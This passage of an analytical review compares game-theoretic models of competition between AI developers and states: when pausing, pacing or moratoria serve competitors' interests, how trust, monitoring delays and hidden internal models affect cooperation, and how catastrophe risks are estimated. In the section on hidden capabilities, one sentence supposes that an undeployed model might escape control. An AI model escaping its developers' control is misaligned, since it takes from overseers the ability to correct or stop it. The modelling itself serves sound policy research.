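*D* cancels even if the two states fear disaster unequally. Tan assumes that *D* is the same for both and leaves other cases to later work, but each state compares its own payoff from leading with its own payoff from following, so its own *D* appears on both sides whatever the other state's is. An extra loss that fell only on the leader, such as legal liability, would not cancel.

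The result does need the two AIs to be equally safe. If they differ, and *S* is 0, the advantage of leading becomes

π(self)*V* − *I* + *D*(π(self) − π(rival))

and *D* is back. A state that thinks its own AI would be safer has an added reason to go first, which grows with the size of the disaster. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and gives Elon Musk's reasons for founding xAI as an example. In the example above, a state that puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6 finds leading better by 70 instead of 30. If both states think this way, a larger danger speeds both of them up.

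The formula can also give a state reason to hold back. A state that puts its own π at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.8 expects leading to be worse than following by 20, and a larger *D* makes it still more willing to let the rival go first. So a shared danger can restrain a competitor that admits it is the less careful one, though such competitors are probably rare.

The most important assumption is that if one state waits, the other deploys. Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where the threshold for a first strike is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which rises with the cost of war. When *S* is 0, a state with no rival to fear has the same threshold. A state that waits in the nuclear standoff gets peace, worth 0, whereas a state that waits in the AGI race gets its rival's AGI and all the danger that comes with it. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so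 a rival's acceleration is the default. But Tan also accepts that a leader could go back to weighing the danger if monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time.

We can relax the assumption by letting the rival wait too. Suppose a year's delay would raise π from 0.8 to 0.9, and each state would then be equally likely to be the one that deploys. With *V* at 50 and *D* at 200, deploying now is worth −10. Waiting is worth −40 if the rival deploys at once and −2.5 if it also waits. So the state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to wait. That threshold falls to 52% if *D* is 400 and to 26% if *D* is 1,000, so when the shared disaster is larger, a state can be less confident that its rival will wait and still do better by waiting.

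Tan's equations leave this out because they compare leading and following at a single moment. The random movement of *V* has no effect on the thresholds, and the paper does not price the option to wait, leaving that to future research. The cancellation therefore applies when a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, and we can infer much less from it about the years before that.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

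Roussel and colleagues let both states choose. The frontrunner leads the laggard by a capability gap, Δ. *W* is again the winner's advantage, and *C* is the cost of losing control. They describe *σ*, technological uncertainty, as doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. In their equations, however, one state always wins, and *σ* measures how much luck determines which one.

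A state that wins after racing takes a 15% risk of disaster, compared with none if it had paused. Racing also gives it an advantage of 0.15 in the contest, on the same scale as Δ. With *σ* at 0.1, racing against an equally capable rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

The model produces four situations, which they call worlds. Putting *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 into their formulas gives these boundaries:

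| Situation | Stable outcome | If the states are equal | If the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | does not arise |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | does not arise | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

So a moratorium can serve both states' interests if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, provided that the states are equals and trust each other. Without trust, the threshold is 8.9. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less, to 0.8 and 5.9 at *W* = 0.7. They also fall if luck matters more, because the speed gained by racing then makes less difference to who wins. At *σ* = 0.2 and *W* = 1, they are 0.8 and 2.2.

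Subversion arises because the frontrunner reduces the risk much more by pausing than the laggard does. With a gap of 0.2, if both race, the risk of disaster is 15%. If only the frontrunner pauses, the risk falls to 5.7%, because it still has a good chance of winning and its AI would be safe. If only the laggard pauses, the risk falls only to 14.6%, because the frontrunner was going to win anyway. The shared danger therefore gives the laggard hardly any reason to pause.

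Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see losing control as harmful, which would bring a moratorium closer. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and 43% of respondents to a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in Britain, and several governments then set up AI safety institutes. More people were taking the danger seriously, but that doesn't necessarily mean *C* had risen, because *C* is how bad a disaster would be compared with winning. People may worry about extinction because they think it is likely, and the model fixes that probability at 15%.

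### Testing the 15%

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% estimate of catastrophic risk largely on *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of more than 2,700 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues also cite an older survey in which the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%.

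This is reasonable as a guess at the total risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the mean answers ranged from 9% to 19% and the medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, though. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while answers about extinction barely changed.

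The larger problem is that the survey's respondents estimated the overall chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, not how much racing would add to it. The model attributes all of that risk to racing, setting it at 15% if developers race and zero if they pause. The most relevant survey question was which speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster. That question covers benefits as well as dangers, so the answers don't settle how much risk speed adds, but they show no consensus that slowing down would be better.

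In a scenario that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These figures are judgements for a worked example, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. In the example, precautions could remove 35 percentage points of the total risk, but the remaining 40% is still large. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that pauses builds a perfectly safe AI.

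Changing the 15% risk in the model also changes how much speed a state gains by racing, because the same number sets both. A state that takes a 30% risk also moves ahead by 0.30. The next table shows how large *C* must be before one of two equal states will pause, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. The middle columns follow the model's formulas. The last two keep the speed gain at 0.15 whatever the risk.

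| Risk from racing | Gain grows, rival pauses | Gain grows, rival races | Gain fixed, rival pauses | Gain fixed, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 75% | any | 300 | any | any |

If the rival is pausing, greater danger makes racing less tempting in both versions. If the rival is racing, greater danger has opposite effects in the two versions. When greater risk brings greater speed, a careful state has almost no chance against a reckless one, so its restraint hardly lowers the risk. When the speed gain is fixed, greater danger makes a state more willing to stop, even alone. The 15% figure therefore matters less than whether the most dangerous shortcuts also save the most time, and there is no reason to expect danger and time saved to increase together.

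### More than two options

Roussel and colleagues give each state only two options because they think governments make coarse choices. Suppose instead that two equal states can choose any level of safety, *s*, as the teams can in the 2013 model. If both are at *s* and one cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/(4*σ*), and winning instead of losing is worth *sW*. The cut also raises the risk by ε in the half of races that it would have won anyway, where a disaster costs it 1 + *C*. The gain and the harm balance when

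*s* = 2*σ*(1 + *C*)/*W*

up to a maximum of 1. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, safety is 0.4 if *C* is 1, 0.8 if *C* is 3, and complete once *C* reaches 4. A larger shared danger does make these competitors more careful, and it does so gradually.

But joint full safety now needs a *C* of 4 instead of 1.6. At *C* = 2, a state whose rival is pausing expects 0.50 from pausing too and 0.45 from taking a 15% risk, so it keeps to the moratorium if those are its only options. If it could take a 5% risk instead, it would expect 0.53. States are therefore tempted by small breaches, which are probably also the hardest to detect. The two-option model also caps the risk a state can take at 15%. At *C* = 1, states free to choose any level of risk would accept 60%.

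The Trust situation also disappears, at least for equal states, because the formula gives only one equilibrium for each value of *C*. Trust therefore depends on treating the decision as all or nothing. The decision might be all or nothing if an agreement banned something large and visible, such as any training run above a certain size. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety, and they expect it to be rational only in very specific circumstances. But the calculation above suggests that partial precautions would be common between equals, since neither state would choose full safety at any *C* below 4.

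The results also depend on the assumption that a state that pauses can still win, so two equal states that both pause each expect 0.5. If a joint pause instead meant that nobody built superintelligence, and each state valued that at 0, the formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* implies that a state sure to win by racing alone would keep racing until *C*, the harm from a disaster, exceeded 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. And if a state that pauses can't win at all, pausing alone no longer lowers the risk, because the rival then wins and brings the same 15% danger. *C* therefore cancels out of the choice between racing and pausing, as it does for Tan.

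### Why the two papers disagree

The papers differ in what they assume happens after a state decides to wait. Tan assumes that the rival deploys an AGI as dangerous as the one the waiting state would have deployed. Roussel and colleagues assume that the rival may pause too, and that even if it races, the waiting state may still win with a safe AI.

Both papers agree over much of the range that a state should race if its rival does, which for two equal states holds when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9. They disagree there about whether to take the rival's racing as given or as a choice that depends on what the rival expects. Above 8.9, Roussel and colleagues would have a state pause even if its rival races, and Tan would not. The advice to pause depends on the pausing state's 18% chance of winning, which lowers the risk of disaster from 15% to 12.3%. If the pausing state had no chance of winning,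 the advice would be the same as Tan's.

Which paper applies depends on the probability of catastrophe if neither side races, if one does, and if both do. Surveys could ask experts for these three numbers instead of a single total. The answers would depend partly on how much precautions slow development and partly on whether only the winner's AI is dangerous. In Gan's model, three equal laboratories contribute equally to the hazard. If one stopped and the others carried on unchanged, the 75% risk would fall to about 60%. Each laboratory's racing would then add about 15 percentage points, far too much for the danger to cancel out of its decision whether to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that accumulating existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

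Whether AI becomes safer with time also matters. In Tan's model, both states benefit from delay because safety research continues. Gan shows that delay can also do harm by exposing people for longer to dangerous systems already in use. A slower race is safer only if safety research reduces the later danger by more than the longer exposure adds.

Finally, one would need to know how the rival would respond to a pause, which is hard to learn from models in which each side chooses only once. According to Gan's summary of Fudenberg and Koh's work, when firms can respond to each other, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

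## Can competitors who watch each other stop in time?

When competitors can see each other and respond, one side's pause may change what the other does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin*, where they ask how far two firms would go without an agreement if each could see what the other was doing.

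### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms start with equal technology and advance at the same fixed speed. Each decides only when to stop, and can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The yearly rate at which disaster arrives, called the hazard, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology advances. The danger comes from advancing, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

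If its rival has stopped, a firm keeps going as long as the rate at which further progress would raise its profits is higher than the hazard. Suppose a year of its own progress raises a firm's profits by 10% and a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 6%, while the hazard starts at 1% a year and doubles every three and a half years. The firm then stops after 11.5 years, when the hazard reaches 10%.

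Fudenberg and Koh prove that two firms that are both still racing will also stop by the time the hazard reaches 10%. They reason backward from the case where only one firm is left. If B has already stopped when the hazard reaches 10%, A gains nothing by going on, so it stops. If both are still racing at that point and A stops, B sees that it is the only firm left and stops as well, so A can end the race by stopping. If A goes on instead, its best case is that B stands still, and even then A gains nothing by going on. A does even worse if B keeps advancing, so both firms stop. With more than two firms, the same argument applies one firm at a time, because each firm that stops leaves a smaller group that would also stop.

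A can stop first, and B will then stop out of self-interest. So, unlike a player in the trust dilemma, A doesn't have to guess what B will do.

The general version of this result bounds how far the technology advances in equilibrium. The upper bound is the point at which a firm would stop if it wrongly believed, at every moment, that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profits from continuing, because it expects to pull ahead when its rival will in fact keep up. The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advances from the starting point. This bound holds because the last firm to stop always has a rival at or beyond the starting point, and the model assumes that a more advanced rival never makes a firm's own progress less worthwhile.

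In the 10% example, the two bounds coincide. Fudenberg and Koh describe them as close in several other cases. In one of these, progress lowers production costs, and the bounds are 0.51 and 0.59 units of time. The bounds can be further apart in another example, where firms compete for shares of a prize. For one setting that Fudenberg and Koh plot, their formulas give bounds of 1.9 and 3.5, and the chance of disaster before the stop is 44% at the lower bound and 78% at the upper.

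The firms may also stop much later than would be best even for themselves. In the 10% example, the chance that disaster strikes before they stop is 36%. If they could bind themselves to stop together, they would stop after 6.9 years, when the hazard reached 4%, because joint progress raises each firm's profits by only 4% a year. The chance of disaster before then would be 14%. Each firm ignores the harm that its progress does to its rival, and watching each other doesn't correct this. Both count a disaster only as a loss of their own profits, so the rest of the world would presumably want them to stop even earlier.

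All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. If the systems already built stay dangerous, a firm instead compares the gain from progress with the yearly increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate (the rate at which the firm marks down future profits). Suppose progress raises profits by 8% a year, the hazard rises by one percentage point a year and the discount rate is 5%. At a hazard of 5%, the ratio is 10%, which is above the 8% gain, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 15%, the ratio is 5%, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. A larger shared danger can then prolong the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less reason to avoid a little more risk.

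### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose now that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The firm that stops first loses profits because its rival, unaware, keeps advancing, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worth it. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are others in which both stop.

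When news travels faster, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second than first, so both may hold out for a while past the upper bound. A firm that holds out gains only the extra profit it makes before it learns that its rival has stopped, and this gain shrinks as the news speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with fast news, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in the news.

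The firms can tolerate long delays in the news if each is sure that the other would stop on hearing it. In the main numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. The hazard is constant at 1 a year, or a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. Fudenberg and Koh don't name the unit of time, but a year is a convenient reading. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average. Late news alone is therefore a weak explanation of why firms race when the danger is this great.

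### How much trust does stopping take?

The result changes when each firm suspects that its rival might be "crazy", Fudenberg and Koh's term for a firm that never stops. A company whose leaders thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. In this model, trust is how likely a firm thinks its rival is to be rational.

Suppose each firm puts this probability at about 8%, with the other numbers as before. The table shows what four plans are worth to a firm, in multiples of its current yearly profit, calculated with Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. For the first two plans, the firm expects a rational rival to stop right away. For the last two, it expects a rational rival to race until it sees the firm stop.

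| Average delay | Stop right away too | Wait to see the rival stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, a firm does best to stop right away if it expects its rival to do so (a payoff of 1.51 against 1.42), and to race if it expects its rival to race (1.18 against 0.86). Both firms stopping at once and both racing forever are therefore equilibria.

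If the delay is cut to one year, the firms no longer stop early. A firm that expects its rival to stop now prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped, because the proof will arrive soon and waiting protects it against a crazy rival. But if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so every equilibrium ends in disaster.

With a three-month delay, waiting for proof is even more attractive, but so is stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow. Stopping first is now worth more than racing forever, so the firms can no longer be certain to race forever in equilibrium. Early stopping returns, but now one firm stops first and the other follows. At this level of trust, the dangerous delays range from about 7 months to about 28.

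Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. When trust is low, firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. In the middle zone, which exists only when news is fairly slow, rational firms may stop immediately or race forever. For the high zone, they prove an upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever. This limit falls with the square of the odds that the rival is rational, but it can be weak. At 8% trust, it is 56% with a three-month delay and still 30% with instant news. At 50% trust and a three-month delay, it is less than 1%.

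Competitors need a minimum of trust, however transparent they are. In this example, the minimum is only about 5%, because the danger is so extreme that trying to end it is worthwhile even when success is unlikely. The minimum is higher with milder numbers. If a firm's own progress raises its profits by 10%, its rival's progress lowers them by 6%, the hazard is 12% and the discount rate is 5%, the minimum is 21% even with instant news.

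### Pausing and starting again

The proof in *Racing to Ruin* depends on stops being permanent, but an AI company that pauses can start again. In their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from zero to full and change it whenever they like. A stop is then less reassuring to a rival, but each firm can also punish the other for speeding up.

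In this model, a safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a hazard rate *λ*, and the danger lasts until the threshold catches up, even if the firms pause. Pacing means holding capability growth to the rate at which safety work and institutions can keep up, which in this model means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

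For a firm at full speed, its own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and a rival's progress at full speed lowers them at rate *β*. With constant growth, a constant hazard and a discount rate *r*, the value of a firm is its current yearly profit divided by *r* plus the hazard minus the growth rate. If both firms start on the threshold and pace, profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) with no hazard. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β* with hazard *λ*. Per unit of current profit, the two values are:

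Pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Racing: 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller. The discount rate appears in both denominators and drops out, leaving:

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right side is the profit growth the two firms give up by pacing together, which is 2% a year with *α* = 0.10, *β* = 0.06 and *g* = 0.5. So two firms with these numbers would both prefer joint pacing if the hazard above the threshold exceeded 2% a year, which adds up to an 18% chance of disaster over ten years.

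If the hazard is less than 2%, permanent joint pacing can't be an equilibrium, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing. Both firms prefer the race, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, though other people who would suffer in a disaster might not prefer it.

Now let the hazard be 3% and the discount rate 5%. If each firm had to choose once and for all between pacing and racing, Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula would give these payoffs, in multiples of current yearly profit:

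| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 33, 33 | 11, 100 |
| **A races** | 100, 11 | 25, 25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. But A can get 100 only if B keeps pacing while A races. If B sees A racing and races too, A gets 25, less than the 33 it had. Joint pacing is therefore stable if each firm paces until either one races, and then races forever.

Joint racing is stable too. If the firms are tied, one that slows down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because its rival keeps advancing the frontier. To rule out a strategy of always racing, the hazard must exceed (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 5% in the example. This higher figure comes from the choice facing a leader on the safety threshold whose rival will race no matter what. By pacing for a year, the leader gives up half a year of progress, and so about 5% of its later profits, but avoids a year of the hazard. It therefore gains by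 slowing down for a while if the hazard is more than 5%.

Below 2%, the firms race. Between 2% and 5%, pacing and always racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above 5%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not. In the middle range, a firm may gain little by continuing to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout.

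Faster progress in safety makes cooperation easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%, because the firms now give up less growth by pacing. But if safety is too far behind, firms race even under the pacing strategy. At a hazard of 3%, two tied firms above the threshold would pause for up to about 6.4 years to let safety catch up. If they had to wait longer, they would rather race and accept the risk.

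In this model, the firms know where the safety threshold is, and it rises at the same speed whatever they do. Real developers know neither the threshold nor the hazard with any precision. If safety research needs access to the newest models, slowing down might also slow that research. The 2% and 5% figures follow from the chosen growth rates, so they show how the two conditions differ but are not estimates of how dangerous AI must become before companies cooperate.

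### Capabilities that a rival can't see

AI companies use models internally before they release them. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new capability only when the company deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that abandons pacing can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

In the example with a 3% hazard, a secret breach would be worth 25 with no lag and would approach 100 as the lag grew very long. Pacing is worth 33, so a breach becomes more attractive when the lag exceeds about 12 years. AI companies don't hide models for nearly that long. But when the hazard is 2.1%, just above the level at which pacing becomes worthwhile, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 13 months. Hidden capabilities therefore matter most when firms only slightly prefer pacing to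 racing. Below a 2% hazard, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, and above 5%, firms can sustain it at any lag. Joint racing is also an equilibrium whatever the lag, so openness about internal models allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They probably understate the case for doing so, because they assume that hidden models create neither profit nor danger until deployment. Even before deployment, a model might escape control or speed up the company's own research.

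Faster news sometimes makes cooperation harder in *Racing to Ruin*, but never in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the trust model of *Racing to Ruin*, the news confirms that the other side has stopped, so a competitor loses less by waiting for the other to stop first when the delay is shorter. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the news exposes a breach, so a shorter delay leaves less time to gain from cheating.

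### Is it dangerous to know more about a rival?

Knowing what a rival is doing mostly helps competitors stop, with the exception just described, but knowing how strong a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. The 2013 model suggested that such knowledge is usually dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who add luck to that model, find that the danger depends on decisiveness, their term for how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and 99% when it is 50.

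When decisiveness is high, public information is riskier than private, because close rivals can see that they are close. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, competitors gain less by cutting safety, and close rivals quickly become more careful. Luck does less to reduce the main danger of private information, which is that weak competitors take risks. In the settings Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private information becomes riskier than public information when decisiveness falls below about 6. As in the 2013 model, complete ignorance, even of one's own strength, is never riskier than private information.

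They use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and knew that the Soviet Union had only 4. The case supports the argument only up to that point, because the build-up continued after the United States learned the truth. By 1965, it had more than 1,000. In another of their cases, secrecy may have helped. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, but its rivals didn't race to match it because they didn't know how advanced its program was.

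Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take and had begun to conceal their work. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is safer when research is early or uncertain, and private knowledge is safer near the finish.

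That advice is awkward for anyone who wants competitors to stop, because competitors most need to see each other's conduct near the finish. But the two results are compatible, because in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state chooses its precautions once and the race always runs to the end. No state can use what it learns to stop or to punish a breach. The researchers acknowledge that information might have a different effect if states could make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour.

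A close race is not always the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that watch each other's technical knowledge grow. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy safely, but its rival may deploy first.

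If enmity is low or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger increases if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology might work, the laggard gambles on it straight away, and the danger falls if it draws level, because it can then compete with something safer. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is behind but close enough to win by cutting a corner. Leaking a leader's knowledge to a rival might therefore calm a desperate laggard or turn a hopeless one into a dangerous one. (These are best-case results, since Stafford and colleagues look at the least risky equilibrium whenever there is more than one.)

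Even sharing safety knowledge can raise the risk of disaster in their model. In one example with low enmity, a leader and a laggard both hold back if deploying their most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If safety research cuts that risk to 16%, both deploy that version, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further safety improvements reduce it. At high enmity, states are more likely to be deploying their riskiest versions already, in which case any improvement in safety helps.

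A leader may also be able to get a laggard to hold back by sharing knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the prize is large, it works only for certain sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

Sometimes a company can't reveal a danger without giving away its progress. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned what to fix, but competitors also learned what Anthropic could build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger and a rival that may speed up because it infers that the laboratory is ahead. In the model, the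 most advanced laboratories keep silent more often because they lose the most from being chased. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence that the laboratory is ahead.

Suppose that 60% of the laboratories with proof of a danger are advanced, and that a rival gains by speeding up if it thinks the laboratory that issued the warning is at least 40% likely to be advanced. When the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. If the benefit of warning is 1.4, Ding's formulas imply that the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, and that advanced laboratories warn less than half as often as the others. A subsidy that raises the benefit to 2.1 produces 50% more warnings, but the rival then speeds up after three-quarters of them. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 40%, so someone who looked only at the published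 warnings wouldn't notice that the race had intensified.

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of a disaster that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory warns only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. With outside rewards, a laboratory may warn for the money even when the danger is greater, so its warnings can fail to reduce the risk.

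There is some evidence that news of progress speeds rivals up. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, though nobody had to give up any safety to work on that problem. Ding also notes that OpenAI expanded a cybersecurity access programme soon after Anthropic's April warning, but it is not possible to tell from the public record whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

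Ding finds that having a confidential channel as well as public warnings can sharply reduce how often a rival speeds up after a public warning. Confidentiality might also help with pacing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms that agree to pace already know that they are level, so opening their laboratories to inspection reveals only whether they are cheating. Real companies don't know whether they are level, and an evaluator's full report could show a rival exactly how far behind it was. An evaluator who announced only whether each company had kept within an agreed limit would reveal much less, though none of these papers models this arrangement.

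## Would a single developer be much safer than several?

If rivalry causes most of the danger, merging the competitors into a single developer should make them far safer. Gan models three laboratories racing through the last stretch of AI development. With his numbers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6% if they all move at the pace that is best for them jointly. A single developer would choose that same pace, because the formula for competing laboratories reduces to the joint formula when there is only one laboratory. But the 6% depends on the developer being very patient and on how much safety research achieves while it waits.

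### Three reasons to hurry

The stretch begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months and is divided between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%, so the laboratory decides only how much to give capability research. At full speed, it uses 50% for capability research and covers the stretch in 18 months. AI speeds up its own development, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

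A capable model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training each stronger model adds further danger. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. The "value of a month" is how much one more month of delay lowers the total hazard, after subtracting the danger of the extra month itself. At full speed, the total hazard is 139 percentage points, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the value of a month is 8.3 points.

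A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the value of a month exceeds a hurdle, which Gan splits into three parts:

- **Discounting.** At 3% a year, this costs 0.25% a month, and a single developer would bear it too.
- **The hazard externality.** A laboratory that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the hazard, and it ignores the benefit to the other two. The value of a month must therefore be three times as large to justify the same delay, which adds 0.5%.
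- **The contest.** Delay also lowers the chance of winning the commercial prize. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55%, compared with 33% if all three are level. This adds 7.5%.

With *N* laboratories, a discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share *π* of the industry's final value, and a contest sensitivity *κ* (how much a month's lead improves the odds), the hurdle is

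*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

For three laboratories it is about 8.3%, so they race at full speed. For one, the second term vanishes and only *r* is left. The table removes the two effects of rivalry separately and then together:

| What drives the choice | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
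| Discounting and contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and externality | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting only | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points (91%) between the race and the joint optimum. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. When a laboratory's own delay removes only a third of the hazard, every advantage of speed, including the advantage in the contest, counts three times as much.

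Laboratories could also remove both effects without merging if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance them all equally. Gan shows that they would then slow to the joint pace. But real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals. Restraint by one laboratory does much less. If one cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

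### How patient is the single developer?

The 75% risk, the 18 months and the three companies all come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend 50% on capability research and then picks the contest sensitivity that makes this an equilibrium, so the model isn't independent evidence that the contest is strong. It does show that if laboratories faced this much danger and still raced this fast, discounting and the externality could not explain it.

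Another explanation is that they don't believe the danger is so great. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the externality push laboratories past 50% even without a contest. If the risk at full speed is 25%, joint restraint lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. The results also depend heavily on how much a lead is worth. If it is worth half as much as Gan assumes, the racing laboratories spend only 8% on capability and the risk is 49%. If it is worth twice as much, they spend 95%, the maximum, and the risk is 81%.

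The results also depend on how productive safety research is. Gan sets this by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, although the AI Futures Project gave that figure for government risk caps, not for a pause. If safety research taught developers nothing, neither racing laboratories nor a single developer would slow down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan's companion paper on a single laboratory, adds that a regulator who limits the risk does not thereby fix the length of the delay, nor does setting a deadline determine the risk.

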